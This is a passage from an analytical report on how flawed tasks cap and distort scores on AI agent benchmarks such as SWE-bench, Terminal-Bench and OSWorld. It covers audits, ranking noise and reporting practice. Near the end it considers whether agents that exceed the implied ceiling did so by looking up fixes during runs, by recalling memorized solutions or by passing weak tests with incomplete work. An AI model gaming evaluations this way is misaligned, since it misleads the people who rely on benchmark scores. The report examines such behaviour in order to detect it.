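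The top 30 submissions passed 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the other tasks. We therefore can't estimate the ceiling by subtracting the flagged 23% from 100% to get 77%, because that treats every flagged task as impossible. We need to know how often valid work on a flagged task passes (ρ in the earlier formulas). Aggarwal and Hu's last experiment lets us estimate ρ roughly. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests of the flagged tasks, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only those tests, and 61% passed.

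An average submission therefore passed about 36 of the 117 flagged tasks under the original tests and another 44 only under the loosened ones. If all 80 patches are valid, the original tests accept 45% of valid work on these tasks, and the ceiling is

1 − 0.234 × (1 − 0.45) ≈ 87%

Some of the 44 are probably wrong. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches on those tasks passed. If 29% of the failed patches on flagged tasks also passed only because the tests had become too weak, the original tests accept about 61% of valid work and the ceiling is about 91%. But if some agents remembered the original fixes, they would have passed more of the flagged tasks than they could have without that memory, and both estimates would be too high.

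OpenAI's figure of 83.6% is unsurprisingly lower, since it was calculated as if no valid work on the flawed tasks passes. A ceiling in the mid to high 80s would fit both studies reasonably well.

### SWE-bench Pro

The July audit started with all 731 public tasks. An automatic filter analyzed each task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as potentially broken. OpenAI then had the flagged tasks reviewed in two ways. In one, AI agents examined each task several times with access to its repository, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. In the other, five software engineers reviewed each task.

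The researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken and the engineers 249. Part of this gap comes from low-coverage tests, which don't affect the ceiling. They were the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks according to the first review and 9.4% according to the second. Removing them brings the two results much closer:

| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| All broken tasks | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
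| Mainly low-coverage tests | about 30 (4.1%) | about 69 (9.4%) |
| Remaining tasks | about 170 (23.3%) | about 180 (24.7%) |
| Ceiling if valid work on the remaining tasks never passes | 76.7% | 75.3% |

Subtracting the low-coverage tasks is valid only if OpenAI's categories separate false accepts from false rejects, which they do imperfectly. The other three categories are overly strict tests and underspecified prompts, which cause false rejects, and misleading prompts, which usually do. But the engineers could give a task several labels, and OpenAI's 9.4% covers tasks for which low coverage was the most common label. If three engineers thought a task's tests checked too little and two thought they were also too strict, the subtraction removes the task even though its tests may reject valid work. The engineers' figure for false-reject flaws could therefore be anywhere from about 25% to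 34%.

The engineers' labels overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases, so the two reviews reached similar totals without picking exactly the same tasks. The reviews were also not fully independent, because the engineers could consult the automatic analysis after forming a first opinion, and both groups saw only the 286 tasks that the filter had selected. If the filter missed flaws in the other 445, both totals are too low.

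Leading models had reached 80.3% on these 731 tasks by the time of the audit. If 23% to 25% of the tasks have false-reject flaws, a model with that score must have passed at least 15% to 20% of the flawed tasks. The ceilings in the table therefore can't be hard limits on a model's score, whatever the reason for those passes.

### Other audits of SWE-bench Pro

Two months before OpenAI's audit, Datacurve compared the checkers of SWE-bench Pro with those of its own competing benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on every task, and had a judge model decide whether each patch solved the problem. SWE-bench Pro's checkers rejected correct solutions 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE's.

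If 24% is the share of valid solutions that fail, it gives a direct estimate of the ceiling without counting flawed tasks. That estimate is 76% for SWE-bench Pro and about 99% for DeepSWE. The SWE-bench Pro figure matches OpenAI's almost exactly, but 900 runs on 30 tasks provide much less information than 900 independent runs would. If most flawed tasks fail every valid solution, the standard error is about eight percentage points. The average also gives more weight to tasks that the models often solve, and Datacurve had an obvious interest in the outcome.

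A LessWrong audit of 100 random tasks, done with Claude, found that lenient tests were the most common problem. This is compatible with OpenAI's results, because OpenAI's filter looked at models' failures and so was less likely to catch false accepts. A commenter on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reported auditing the whole set and finding that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, because of ambiguity or overly strict tests.

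Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 258 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks (35%), again counting only overly strict tests. The judges gave 115 of these the worst grade, for tests that check how the programmer wrote the fix. The tests for the other 143 accept only one of several valid choices, though an agent may well make that choice. The judges caught 78% of the tasks that others had already repaired for overly strict tests, a lower share than on SWE-bench Verified. Their false-alarm rate on SWE-bench Pro is uncertain because they had no set of its tasks known to be sound.

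### Scale AI's repaired version

Scale AI, which developed SWE-bench Pro, published a repaired edition in October 2026. Dan and colleagues describe a much more expensive review than OpenAI's. AI agents flagged 200 tasks in the last of several rounds, and 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours deciding whether each flag was correct. A final pass then covered the rest of the benchmark. In total, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and removed 89, or 66% of the original 731:

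| Defect | Repaired | Removed | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 | False rejects |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | False rejects |
| Faulty checker or environment | 228 | 19 | Mostly false rejects |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | Mostly false accepts |
| Instructions give away the solution | 18 | 4 | An easier task |
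| Other | 15 | 6 | Little or none |

Of the 228 checker and environment repairs, 223 changed only grading files. Many of these edits made the checker run only the relevant tests instead of the whole repository's tests, which prevents occasional crashes and timeouts. Before the repair, a checker with that problem may still have graded nearly every valid patch correctly, so it would be a mistake to treat 66% as a flaw rate and put the old ceiling at 34%.

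A more useful count leaves those repairs out. Unstated requirements and contradictions affected 156 tasks. Adding the 19 tasks that Dan and colleagues removed because of the checker or environment makes 175, or 24%. This is again close to OpenAI's result, though partly by coincidence. Most of the 119 repairs for unstated requirements added short details, such as an exact value or the order of a list, and agents could have guessed some of these.

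How often agents guessed correctly is uncertain, but 27 tasks with repaired instructions suggest a limit. On 18 of them, every agent configuration that had tried the old version failed. At least one configuration passed each of the other nine, so the average pass rate on the 27 was at most a third. If the same limit held for all 175 tasks, the old ceiling would lie between 76% and 84%. However, the 27 may not be typical, and some of the old passes may not have come from honest work.

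The repair process also tested directly whether a task's instructions were enough to pass its hidden tests, which the original benchmark had not done. After someone edited the instructions, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a solution from the new text alone. The edit went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. A pass shows that a competent programmer can succeed without inside knowledge, though it doesn't prove that every valid solution will pass.

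On the 642 tasks of the new edition, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, and at least one system solved every task. If those passes reflect valid work, the new ceiling is at least about 99%. Dan and colleagues block access to outside sources during a run but acknowledge they can't rule out memorization. We also can't tell from the score how far the old ceiling fell short, because the new edition leaves out 89 tasks and runs under different rules.

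### Terminal-Bench before and after repairs

Terminal-Bench allows a cleaner comparison because its maintainers kept all 89 tasks when they moved from version 2.0 to 2.1. They revised 28 of them (31%). Eleven of the revised tasks were identified in an earlier audit by the AI developer Z.ai, and five in public reports. Buchanan and colleagues used AI agents to find 14. The agents read the tasks, past runs and users' complaints, and ran the reference solutions. Two tasks came from more than one source. Maintainers approved every change.

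In 16 of the 28 tasks, the instructions and tests did not match. Twelve had broken because outside software or websites had changed, and eight had unsuitable environments or too little time, memory or computing power. Some tasks had more than one problem. Buchanan and colleagues generally repaired a mismatch by making the tests accept any correct solution. Z.ai had more often added the tests' requirements to the instructions, which can reveal part of the answer. Dan and colleagues never changed a test to match its instructions, reasoning that this alters what the benchmark measures.

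Testing the same agents before and after repairs is the most direct way to measure what flawed tasks cost. An audit requires a judgment about whether a valid solution would fail, whereas here one can watch solutions that used to fail begin to pass. Suppose that a repair changes only the checker, raising the chance that it passes valid work from α to α′ and changing the chance that it passes invalid work from β to β′. An agent that solves the task with probability a will see its pass rate change by

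a(α′ − α) + (1 − a)(β′ − β)

For the ideal agent, a is 1, so its score changes by exactly as much as the ceiling. For a real agent, the first term is smaller because a fairer checker doesn't help when the agent's solution is wrong. The second term is negative if the repair also removes false accepts. An average gain in score therefore usually understates the rise in the ceiling.

Among 14 combinations of model and agent software listed on Snorkel AI's leaderboard page, *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, twelve scored higher on version 2.1 than on the earlier version and two scored slightly lower. The average gain was about 4.8 points. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, rising from 58.0% to 70.1%, while GPT-5.4 in Codex gained only 1.3 points. Over a larger set of 19 agents, the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.958, and the two weakest agents were less accurate on version 2.1.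 Nineteen of the 28 revised tasks were hard, so weak agents produced few valid solutions that the old tests could wrongly reject.

The pass rates for individual tasks allow an estimate of the old ceiling. If the new checker accepts all valid work, neither checker accepts invalid work, and the repair hasn't made the task easier, then the pass rate was aα before and is a now. Dividing the first by the second gives α. These are the eight tasks whose pass rates rose by more than 20 points:

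| Task | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 | Estimated α in 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5.0% | 80.0% | 0.06 |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5.0% | 69.2% | 0.07 |
| polyglot-rust-c | 5.0% | 66.7% | 0.07 |
| sam-cell-seg | 0.0% | 53.3% | 0.00 |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15.0% | 66.7% | 0.22 |
| mteb-retrieve | 15.0% | 41.7% | 0.36 |
| adaptive-rejection-sampler | 31.7% | 58.3% | 0.54 |
| install-windows-3.11 | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.00 |

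In version 2.0, an ideal agent would have lost about 6.7 of these eight tasks on average, which puts the ceiling at 92.5%. Including the nine other tasks with smaller gains raises the expected loss to nine tasks and lowers the ceiling to 90%, but some of those gains may be due to chance. Both ceilings are well above the 69% obtained by treating all 28 revised tasks as impossible, because only three of the 28 had a pass rate of zero before the repairs.

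The pass rates of ten revised tasks fell. Some fell by only a few points, which may not be meaningful, but the pass rate of overfull-hbox fell from 53.3% to 36.7% because the revision fixed a fault in the task's environment. The fault had left the checker without the correct answer to compare against, so it accepted wrong outputs. Removing these false accepts could lower a weak agent's score without changing the ceiling.

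The estimate of 90% to 92.5% is also uncertain in both directions. Some repairs clarified the instructions or gave agents more memory, which could have helped agents solve the tasks as well as getting valid solutions accepted. If so, the old checker rejected fewer valid solutions than the ratio implies, and the old ceiling was higher than estimated. If the new checker still rejects some valid solutions, the old ceiling was lower. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points, or almost 11 tasks, which is more than the estimated loss for an ideal agent. If the estimate is right, chance or easier tasks must have contributed to that gain.

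Defects can also affect one agent's software but not another's. Z.ai reported that changes to the task environments alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. One of these changes installed a standard utility that Claude Code needed to run without crashing. An ideal agent that used different software would not have lost points because of the missing utility.

Buchanan and colleagues report that no task in version 2.1 remains unsolved. This is limited evidence about the ceiling, because a task counts as solved after a single pass, which could be a false accept. The pass rate on make-doom-for-mips is only 1.7%. *LemonHarness Technical Report* (2026) gives better evidence. It describes agent software that was tested with GPT-5.5 and scored 94.4%, 92.1% and 88.8% in its three runs on version 2.1, an average of 91.8%. If nearly all of these passes were valid and obtained without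 cheating, the ceiling of version 2.1 is probably at least about 92%.

More than half of the failed runs on version 2.1 ended because the agent ran out of time. Buchanan and colleagues had checked that the reference solution and tests fit within the time limits, and left a margin wherever they raised a limit. When they gave agents up to 32 times as long, a gap of about 20 points between GPT-5.4's scores in two different programs mostly disappeared. Timeouts don't lower the ceiling if a valid solution fits comfortably within the limit, but a slow agent can score well below the ceiling even if it has the skill to do the tasks.

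Buchanan and colleagues also applied this audit method outside Terminal-Bench, to 34 random tasks from a draft of Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 benchmarks. The Harbor team then reviewed all 34 by hand. They confirmed defects in 12 of the 14 tasks the AI agents had flagged and found three more defects the agents had missed, including a wrong reference answer. That suggests a flaw rate of 35% to 44%, counting all flaws. The developers had rewritten many of the tasks in a common format, so some of the defects may not exist in the original benchmarks.

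### OSWorld and WebArena

For computer-use benchmarks, the best evidence comes from Dong and colleagues' audit of 150 failed runs. Of the 57 failed runs in OSWorld, 10 (17.5%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 29%) should not have counted against the agent. In eight of these, the agent had reached the goal in a way the checker missed, and the other two were on broken tasks.

This share of failed runs again has to be converted to a share of all runs. The GPT-5 agent mentioned earlier, which scored 57.6% on OSWorld, failed 42.4% of the time. If 17.5% of those failures were wrong verdicts, they made up 7.4% of all its runs, and the ceiling can't be much above 93%. The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 70.2%, gives an upper limit of about 95%. A benchmark has only one ceiling, but the results differ because the calculation uses the same error rate for both agents, when a stronger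 agent's failures probably include a larger share of wrong verdicts.

The results for the four other benchmarks vary widely:

| Benchmark | Failed runs | Valid work rejected | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

These samples are too small to rank the benchmarks. Even if 10% of WorkArena's failure verdicts were wrong, a sample of 24 would contain no wrong verdicts about 8% of the time.

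The runs were also hard to judge. On the 104 runs that both AI models and both groups of people reviewed, the share each considered wrongly failed ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. These runs included every case on which the models disagreed, so they were harder than average. Without screenshots, one model found eight cases of rejected valid work instead of 14, and the other found six instead of ten. An auditor who reads only an agent's text and actions could therefore overestimate the ceiling.

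For τ-bench, the best-documented errors are the false accepts described earlier, which don't lower its ceiling.

### Implied ceilings

The table gives flaw rates as shares of all tasks unless noted otherwise. Most of the ceilings assume that valid work on tasks with false-reject flaws never passes. The exceptions, which allow for some passes, are the estimates from Aggarwal and Hu's results on SWE-bench Verified, the upper end of the range for Dan and colleagues, and the Terminal-Bench figures.

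| Benchmark | Audit | Sample | All flaws | False-reject flaws | Implied ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Brand and Denain | 40 unsolved tasks | Not measured | 5–10% | 90–95% |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | 138 tasks that o3 found hard | 16.4% | 15–16.4% | 84–85% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 tasks | Not measured | 23% | 87–91% |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI, agents and researcher | 286 flagged tasks | 27.4% | About 23% | 77% |
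| SWE-bench Pro | OpenAI, engineers | The same 286 tasks | 34.1% | About 25% | 75% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Aggarwal and Hu | All 731 tasks | Not measured | 35% | 65% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Dan and colleagues | All 731 tasks | 66% repaired or removed | About 24% | 76–84% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Datacurve, in VentureBeat | 30 random tasks | Not measured | 24% of valid solutions | 76% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Buchanan and colleagues | All 89 tasks | 31% | 9–19% | 90–93% |
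| OSWorld | Dong and colleagues | 57 failed runs | Not measured | 17.5% of failed runs | At most 93–95% |

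## How task errors affect rankings and what to report

Many people read a leaderboard to see which agent is better, and task errors can change the answer long before any agent reaches the ceiling. Suppose agent A can solve 80 of a benchmark's 100 tasks and agent B can solve 76. Different errors would change their scores as follows:

| Errors in the benchmark | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 76 |
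| Ten tasks that both can solve reject every valid solution | 70 | 66 |
| Ten tasks reject every valid solution, and only A can solve four of them | 70 | 70 |
| Ten tasks that both can solve have a hidden requirement, which A meets twice and B seven times | 72 | 73 |
| Weak tests pass two of A's wrong solutions and eight of B's | 82 | 84 |

If every agent loses the same tasks, the order stays the same. In the third row, the errors also apply equally to both agents, but they affect the hard tasks that gave A its lead. In the last two rows, B overtakes A even though it can't solve more tasks than A. B may be better at guessing what a project's maintainers would do, or it may write fixes that handle only the obvious cases, which are often the ones the tests cover.

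If the checker's error rates are the same for every task and agent, the score identity from earlier implies that the observed gap between two agents is the true gap multiplied by α − β. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, a true gap of four points becomes 2.4 points. The order is still right on average, but detecting the smaller gap takes almost three times as many tasks.

### Stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified

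*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on weak tests. It used GPT-5 to write additional tests for SWE-bench Verified, starting with tests for code that the reference solution affects but the original tests never run. GPT-5 then wrote patches that were meant to be subtly wrong and that passed the existing tests, and three models voted on whether each patch was equivalent to the reference solution. GPT-5 added a test to catch any wrong patch that still passed, and loosened any test that an equivalent patch failed.

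In one Django task, the agent has to change how the program passes a password to the PostgreSQL database client. The original test uses only the password "secret". The reference solution converts the password to text first, because the function that starts the client accepts only text. Twenty-five submitted patches skip the conversion and would fail if the password were a number, so the new test rejects them. The new test arguably adds a hidden requirement of its own, since the request was only to change how the password is passed.

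The new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents, or 19.8%. Scores fell by 14.6 points on average, and the leading agent dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. Before calculating these results, Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and corrected those for 53 tasks, which were too closely tied to the reference solution. Leaving out the 53 tasks reduces the rejections to 1,683, so almost a quarter of the rejections come from tasks whose new tests were originally too strict.

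Much smaller corrections also change the rankings. By their count, the tests from the earlier project *UTBoost* (2025) reject only 105 of the same patches, about 1%, but this changes the positions of 24 of the 30 agents.

### Why neighboring agents change places

Dong, Zhan and Hu used the stricter tests to check whether such changes are meaningful. The tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, with a range of 10.8% to 23.2% across agents. These rejection rates differ by more than chance would explain, with a typical spread of about two percentage points. But neighbors on the leaderboard are typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, or one or two tasks out of 500.

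The corrected verdicts reversed the order of eight of the 18 pairs of neighboring agents with different scores. When Dong, Zhan and Hu instead deleted the same share of each agent's passes at random, about eight pairs also reversed, with a 95% range of 4 to 11. The reversals are therefore not strong evidence that weak tests had produced the wrong order. The original order of neighbors was mostly noise, and almost any change of that size would have reordered them.

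The corrections did matter for larger groups. Before the corrections, 23 of the top 30 agents were statistically indistinguishable from the leader, but afterward only five were. The 18 agents that dropped out of the leading group remained almost tied with one another.

These results treat the stricter tests as correct and cover only false accepts. Nobody has published false-reject rates for each agent, so Dong, Zhan and Hu simulated them. When they gave all agents the same rate, between 5% and 25%, correcting for it separated no agents that were next to each other in the ranking. When the rates varied by agent, the correction separated some neighboring agents in at most 9% of simulations.

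### Grouping agents into tiers

If the order of neighboring agents is noise, a leaderboard can group agents into tiers. Dong, Zhan and Hu go down the ranking and add agents to a tier until one is significantly worse than the tier's top agent. That agent starts the next tier.

The leading agent is probably in first place partly through luck, so the test must allow for this. It compares agents task by task, then repeatedly shuffles their names within each task, as if all the agents were equally good, and records the largest standardized difference between any two agents in each shuffle. An observed difference counts only if it is larger than nearly all of these. This keeps the chance of finding a difference between equally good agents at about 5%, while a more common correction found one in 11% to 24% of simulations.

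By this method, the top ten agents form a single tier on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0. They form two tiers on OSWorld-Verified, where only seven of the ten had per-task results. In September 2024, the top ten on SWE-bench Verified spanned 19.2 points and formed three tiers. The current top ten span 3.6 points, and the test can reliably detect only differences of about 6.3 points or more.

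A simpler calculation shows why small score gaps carry so little information. Only tasks that one agent passes and the other fails help show which is better. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, found that agents ranked next to each other in the top 30 typically get different results on 61 of the 500 tasks, while their totals differ by one task. For the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, one agent would have to pass at least 39 of those 61 tasks, a lead of 17 tasks or 3.4 percentage points.

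Agents in the same tier aren't necessarily equally good, and the boundaries between tiers depend on the method. Liu and colleagues divided the top 30 agents into tiers of 8, 12 and 10, but correcting for multiple comparisons left only two tiers, of 19 and 11. A leaderboard that publishes tiers should therefore say how it formed them.

### What the top ten solve together

Dong, Zhan and Hu also found that the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified together solve 91% of the tasks, although none solves more than about 80% alone. They cite this as evidence that the agents have not hit a ceiling. The result does show that the tests reject every solution these agents submit on at most 9% of the tasks, and that each agent fails some tasks that another passes.

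The 91% figure counts a task as solved if any of ten agents passes it, so it should be compared with the ceiling for ten attempts and not read as an estimate of the noise ceiling. Ten agents also have ten chances to produce a false accept or remember the original fix. In its 2026 audit, OpenAI judged 82 tasks to be flawed, which leaves 418. The ten agents together passed about 455, so they must have passed at least about 37 of the flawed tasks.

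The tasks that all ten agents fail could be hard or broken. In a slightly earlier snapshot, Liu and colleagues counted 51 of them. Human reviewers had estimated that a third of these would take a programmer more than an hour, and that about half of the tasks that all ten agents solve would take under 15 minutes. This suggests that many of the 51 are simply hard. But a longer fix has more details that a task description can omit, so some may be both hard and flawed.

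### When the checker never runs

A leaderboard can be wrong even if its tasks and grading rules are sound. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which runs many models under shared software. HAL had tested nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks, using both agent software written for the benchmark (Tool-Calling) and a general-purpose agent program (the Generalist). On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, the Generalist scored 13 points lower. This gap could easily have been taken as evidence that general-purpose agents do much worse on specialized work.

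The gap came from how conversations ended. In τ-bench, the checker runs only if the agent transfers the customer to a human or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The Generalist usually sent a closing message and quit, and the simulated customer often never replied. When that happened, the checker didn't run and HAL stored the conversation as a failure. The checker graded 98% of Tool-Calling's conversations but only 51% of the Generalist's.

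Liu graded the rest by replaying the agents' recorded actions under the benchmark's own rule. The Generalist's pass rate rose from 30% to 43%, and the gap disappeared. Most of the gain came from tasks that even an agent that does nothing can pass, because the correct end state is an unchanged database. But the same lenient rule had already applied to Tool-Calling. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist's pass rate rose from 28% to 33%, and in every newly passed conversation the agent had made the required change.

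The two programs are still hard to rank for an individual model. The Generalist trailed for eight of the nine models before the correction and for seven afterward, often by only a few points. HAL's maintainers reproduced the error and added a warning to the leaderboard within five weeks, but they have not changed the published scores.

Changes to a checker can also reorder agents. Liu regraded saved runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, with different versions of its checker:

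| Regraded runs | What had changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | An announced repair to the checker | One model rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth |
| Airline | The criteria for 14 of 50 tasks | Scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and two models swapped places |
| Telecom | The regrading software failed to recognize one agent's name and left out the customer's tools | Four scores fell by 59 to 82 points |

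The telecom run produced no error that would have stopped anyone from publishing the scores. Even without a bug, the choice of grading rule can change which model ranks higher. *Rollout Cards* (2026) applied different graders to the same τ-bench runs, which changed scores by 16.9 points and reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### What a score report should contain

Current papers rarely give enough detail for readers to detect such problems. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their evaluations. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older, non-agent benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight fully identified the software environment in which the agents ran. One person did the scoring, so the averages are rough.

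A useful report would include at least the following. The example uses the invented benchmark of 200 tasks from earlier:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Score | 78% (156 of 200 tasks, one run each) |
| Runs graded | 200 of 200 |
| Flaw rate and method | 15% of tasks can reject valid work; engineers reviewed 100 random tasks and found 15 |
| Noise ceiling | 87.5%, with a 95% interval of 82% to 93% |
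| Score on tasks found sound | 88% (75 of 85) |
| False accepts | 4 of 40 randomly chosen passes were wrong |
| Versions | Tasks, checker, environment and agent software |

Readers should compare the first score with the ceiling of 87.5%, and the score on sound tasks with a ceiling near 100%. Wang and colleagues recommend publishing both scores. Ganhotra (2026) makes a similar proposal in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* and wants every leaderboard to include an audit trail. The trail has to list the verdict on each task so that others can calculate the second score. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published its conclusions about SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro but not its labels for individual tasks.

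Reporting the number of graded runs would have exposed the HAL error. When some runs cannot be graded, *AGIBenchmark* (2026) sensibly calculates the score twice, once as if they had all failed and once as if they had all passed. For the Generalist, with about half of its conversations ungraded, this would have given a range of roughly 30% to 79%, which is far too wide to show that it was worse. But *AGIBenchmark* counts a run that exceeds its time limit as an ordinary failure, so a report should also state the limit. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) includes time limits in its minimum disclosures.

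When a checker changes, Liu recommends publishing the results for each task before and after the change, so that readers can see whether a model improved or only its grading changed.

### Deleting or repairing flawed tasks

Deleting the flawed tasks that an audit finds is the easiest fix, but it can change what the benchmark measures. Suppose a benchmark has 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones. Agent A solves 57 easy tasks and 24 hard ones, for a total of 81. Agent B solves all 60 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, for a total of 80. Now suppose we delete 20 flawed hard tasks, including half of the hard tasks each agent solved. A then scores 69 out of 80 and B scores 70. B now leads because hard tasks make up a smaller share of the benchmark.

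Flawed tasks tend to be hard. Of the 28 tasks that Buchanan and colleagues revised for Terminal-Bench 2.1, 19 were hard. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that multiple-choice questions with writing flaws were generally harder and better at separating strong models from weak ones. Some of that difficulty may come from the flaws, but deleting the questions also removes the real difficulty.

Deleting flawed tasks can make it harder to tell models apart. The repaired edition of SWE-bench Pro has a subset of 51 hard tasks, of which GPT-6 Astra solves 46 and Gemini 3.8 Flash solves 30. The two are about tied on the other 591 tasks. Dan and colleagues chose the subset partly because models had failed its tasks, which exaggerates the differences. But they had edited the instructions of 39 of the 51 tasks, so deleting every task that needed such edits would have removed most of the evidence that separates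 these two models.

The way auditors find flaws can also make deletion unfair. If they examine only the tasks that one model failed, deleting any of those tasks will raise that model's score. Other models that passed some of the deleted tasks will gain less or may even lose points.

Large changes in rank after deletion are also weak evidence that the new order is better. When Wang and colleagues removed every flagged task from SWE-bench Verified, some agents moved by eight places, but the agents ranked fourth to fifteenth afterward were within 0.8 points of one another. Deleting tasks that every agent fails raises all the scores without changing their order. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 209 tasks on which the top 20 agents' results differed, the spread of the top 30 agents' scores grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but none of the 29 pairs of adjacent agents became statistically distinguishable.

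Repair avoids these problems, but it can loosen a test too much, give away the answer, or add new flaws. In *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026), AI models rewrote flawed questions from one benchmark, and an automatic checker found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the revised questions.

Dan and colleagues therefore repaired a task when its instructions needed fixing and usually discarded it when its tests did. They also discarded tasks whose tests depended on incidental details of the reference solution, because stating those requirements would have revealed the solution. This seems sensible, although it loses tasks that better tests could have saved. On Terminal-Bench, where the maintainers kept every task, the repairs left the broad ranking almost unchanged, though some agents moved by up to three places.

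Either way, the benchmark becomes a different test and needs a new version number. Buchanan and colleagues recommend numbered releases with a public record of every change. τ²-bench now lists results from versions 1 and 2 separately, with a warning not to compare them.

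## What a score above the ceiling can mean

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners, scored about ten points above the ceiling that OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had implied two months earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a score of 93.9%, averaged over five runs, while the implied ceiling was about 83.6%. Anthropic reported 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 in June and had stopped listing the benchmark by September.

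How far these scores exceed the ceiling depends on which audit is right:

| Audit | Implied ceiling | Tasks above it at 93.9% | Tasks above it at 95.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 90–95% | 0–20 | 3–28 |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 87–91% | 15–35 | 23–43 |
| OpenAI | 84–85% | 45–52 | 53–60 |

The counting bound from earlier gives the minimum number of flawed tasks a model must have passed to reach its score. Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% means about 470 passes. OpenAI found no fault with 418 tasks, so even if Mythos Preview passed all of those, it must also have passed at least 52 of the 82 flawed ones, or 63%. A score of 95.5% raises the minimum to 73%. The real numbers are probably higher, since if Mythos Preview failed just 2% of the 418, it passed about 60 of the 82.

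On SWE-bench Pro, both the scores and the implied ceilings are lower. Mythos Preview scored 77.8%, Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, and the latest result, in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, is 81.2%. OpenAI's audit implies a ceiling of 75% to 77%, or 66% after also subtracting the tasks whose tests are merely too weak. If the ceiling is 75% to 77%, a model that scores 81.2% must have passed at least 19% to 24% of the tasks with false-reject flaws. This is much weaker evidence than on SWE-bench Verified. The repairs by Dan and colleagues are compatible with a ceiling as high as 84%, and no reported score in Anthropic's own tests exceeds that.

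Mythos Preview did not come close to the estimated ceilings on other benchmarks. It scored 82% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the ceiling was probably 90% to 93%, and 79.6% on OSWorld.

### Five explanations

Luck can't explain a gap of ten points in an average of five runs. That leaves five explanations, and each predicts something different about the flawed tasks:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
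| The audit overcounted flaws | Programmers who haven't seen the published fix also pass many of these tasks, often with different solutions |
| The agent inferred the unstated requirements | Pass rates rise with skill, on private projects too, but stay low where a requirement is arbitrary |
| Weak tests accepted incomplete work | The passing solutions fail stricter tests |
| The agent looked up the fix during the run | Records of the run show the search, and the passes disappear when the agent has no access to the web or the project's later history |
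| The model memorized the fix | The passes remain without outside access, and the solutions share arbitrary details with the reference solution |

Several of these can be true at once, even on a single task. An agent might infer most of a hidden requirement and remember the rest.

### Overcounted flaws and good guesses

Overcounting flawed tasks could account for almost the whole gap. Under Brand and Denain's more lenient standard, 5% of the tasks are flawed, so the ceiling is 95% and Mythos 5's score is only two or three tasks above it, which hardly needs explaining. But if that standard is right, OpenAI's reviewers were badly wrong. They described the 82 tasks as extremely difficult or impossible for anyone, yet valid work would have to pass them at least 63% of the time to produce a score of 93.9%.

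One way to check this is to give the task descriptions to programmers who have seen neither the tests nor the original fix. This is better than pointing out that models now pass the tasks, because that is the fact in dispute. Dan and colleagues ran this check on tasks they repaired in SWE-bench Pro, but nobody seems to have tried it on OpenAI's 82 tasks.

Inference is harder to separate from overcounting, because a requirement that one reviewer considers hidden may be obvious to someone who knows the code better. OpenAI tried to exclude such cases from its audit of SWE-bench Pro, but a strong model may still infer more than the reviewers expected. It can read a whole repository in minutes, and many names are fairly predictable. Someone who writes a helper function to get type annotations might well call it `get_annotation`, the name that the tests for pylint-4551 require.

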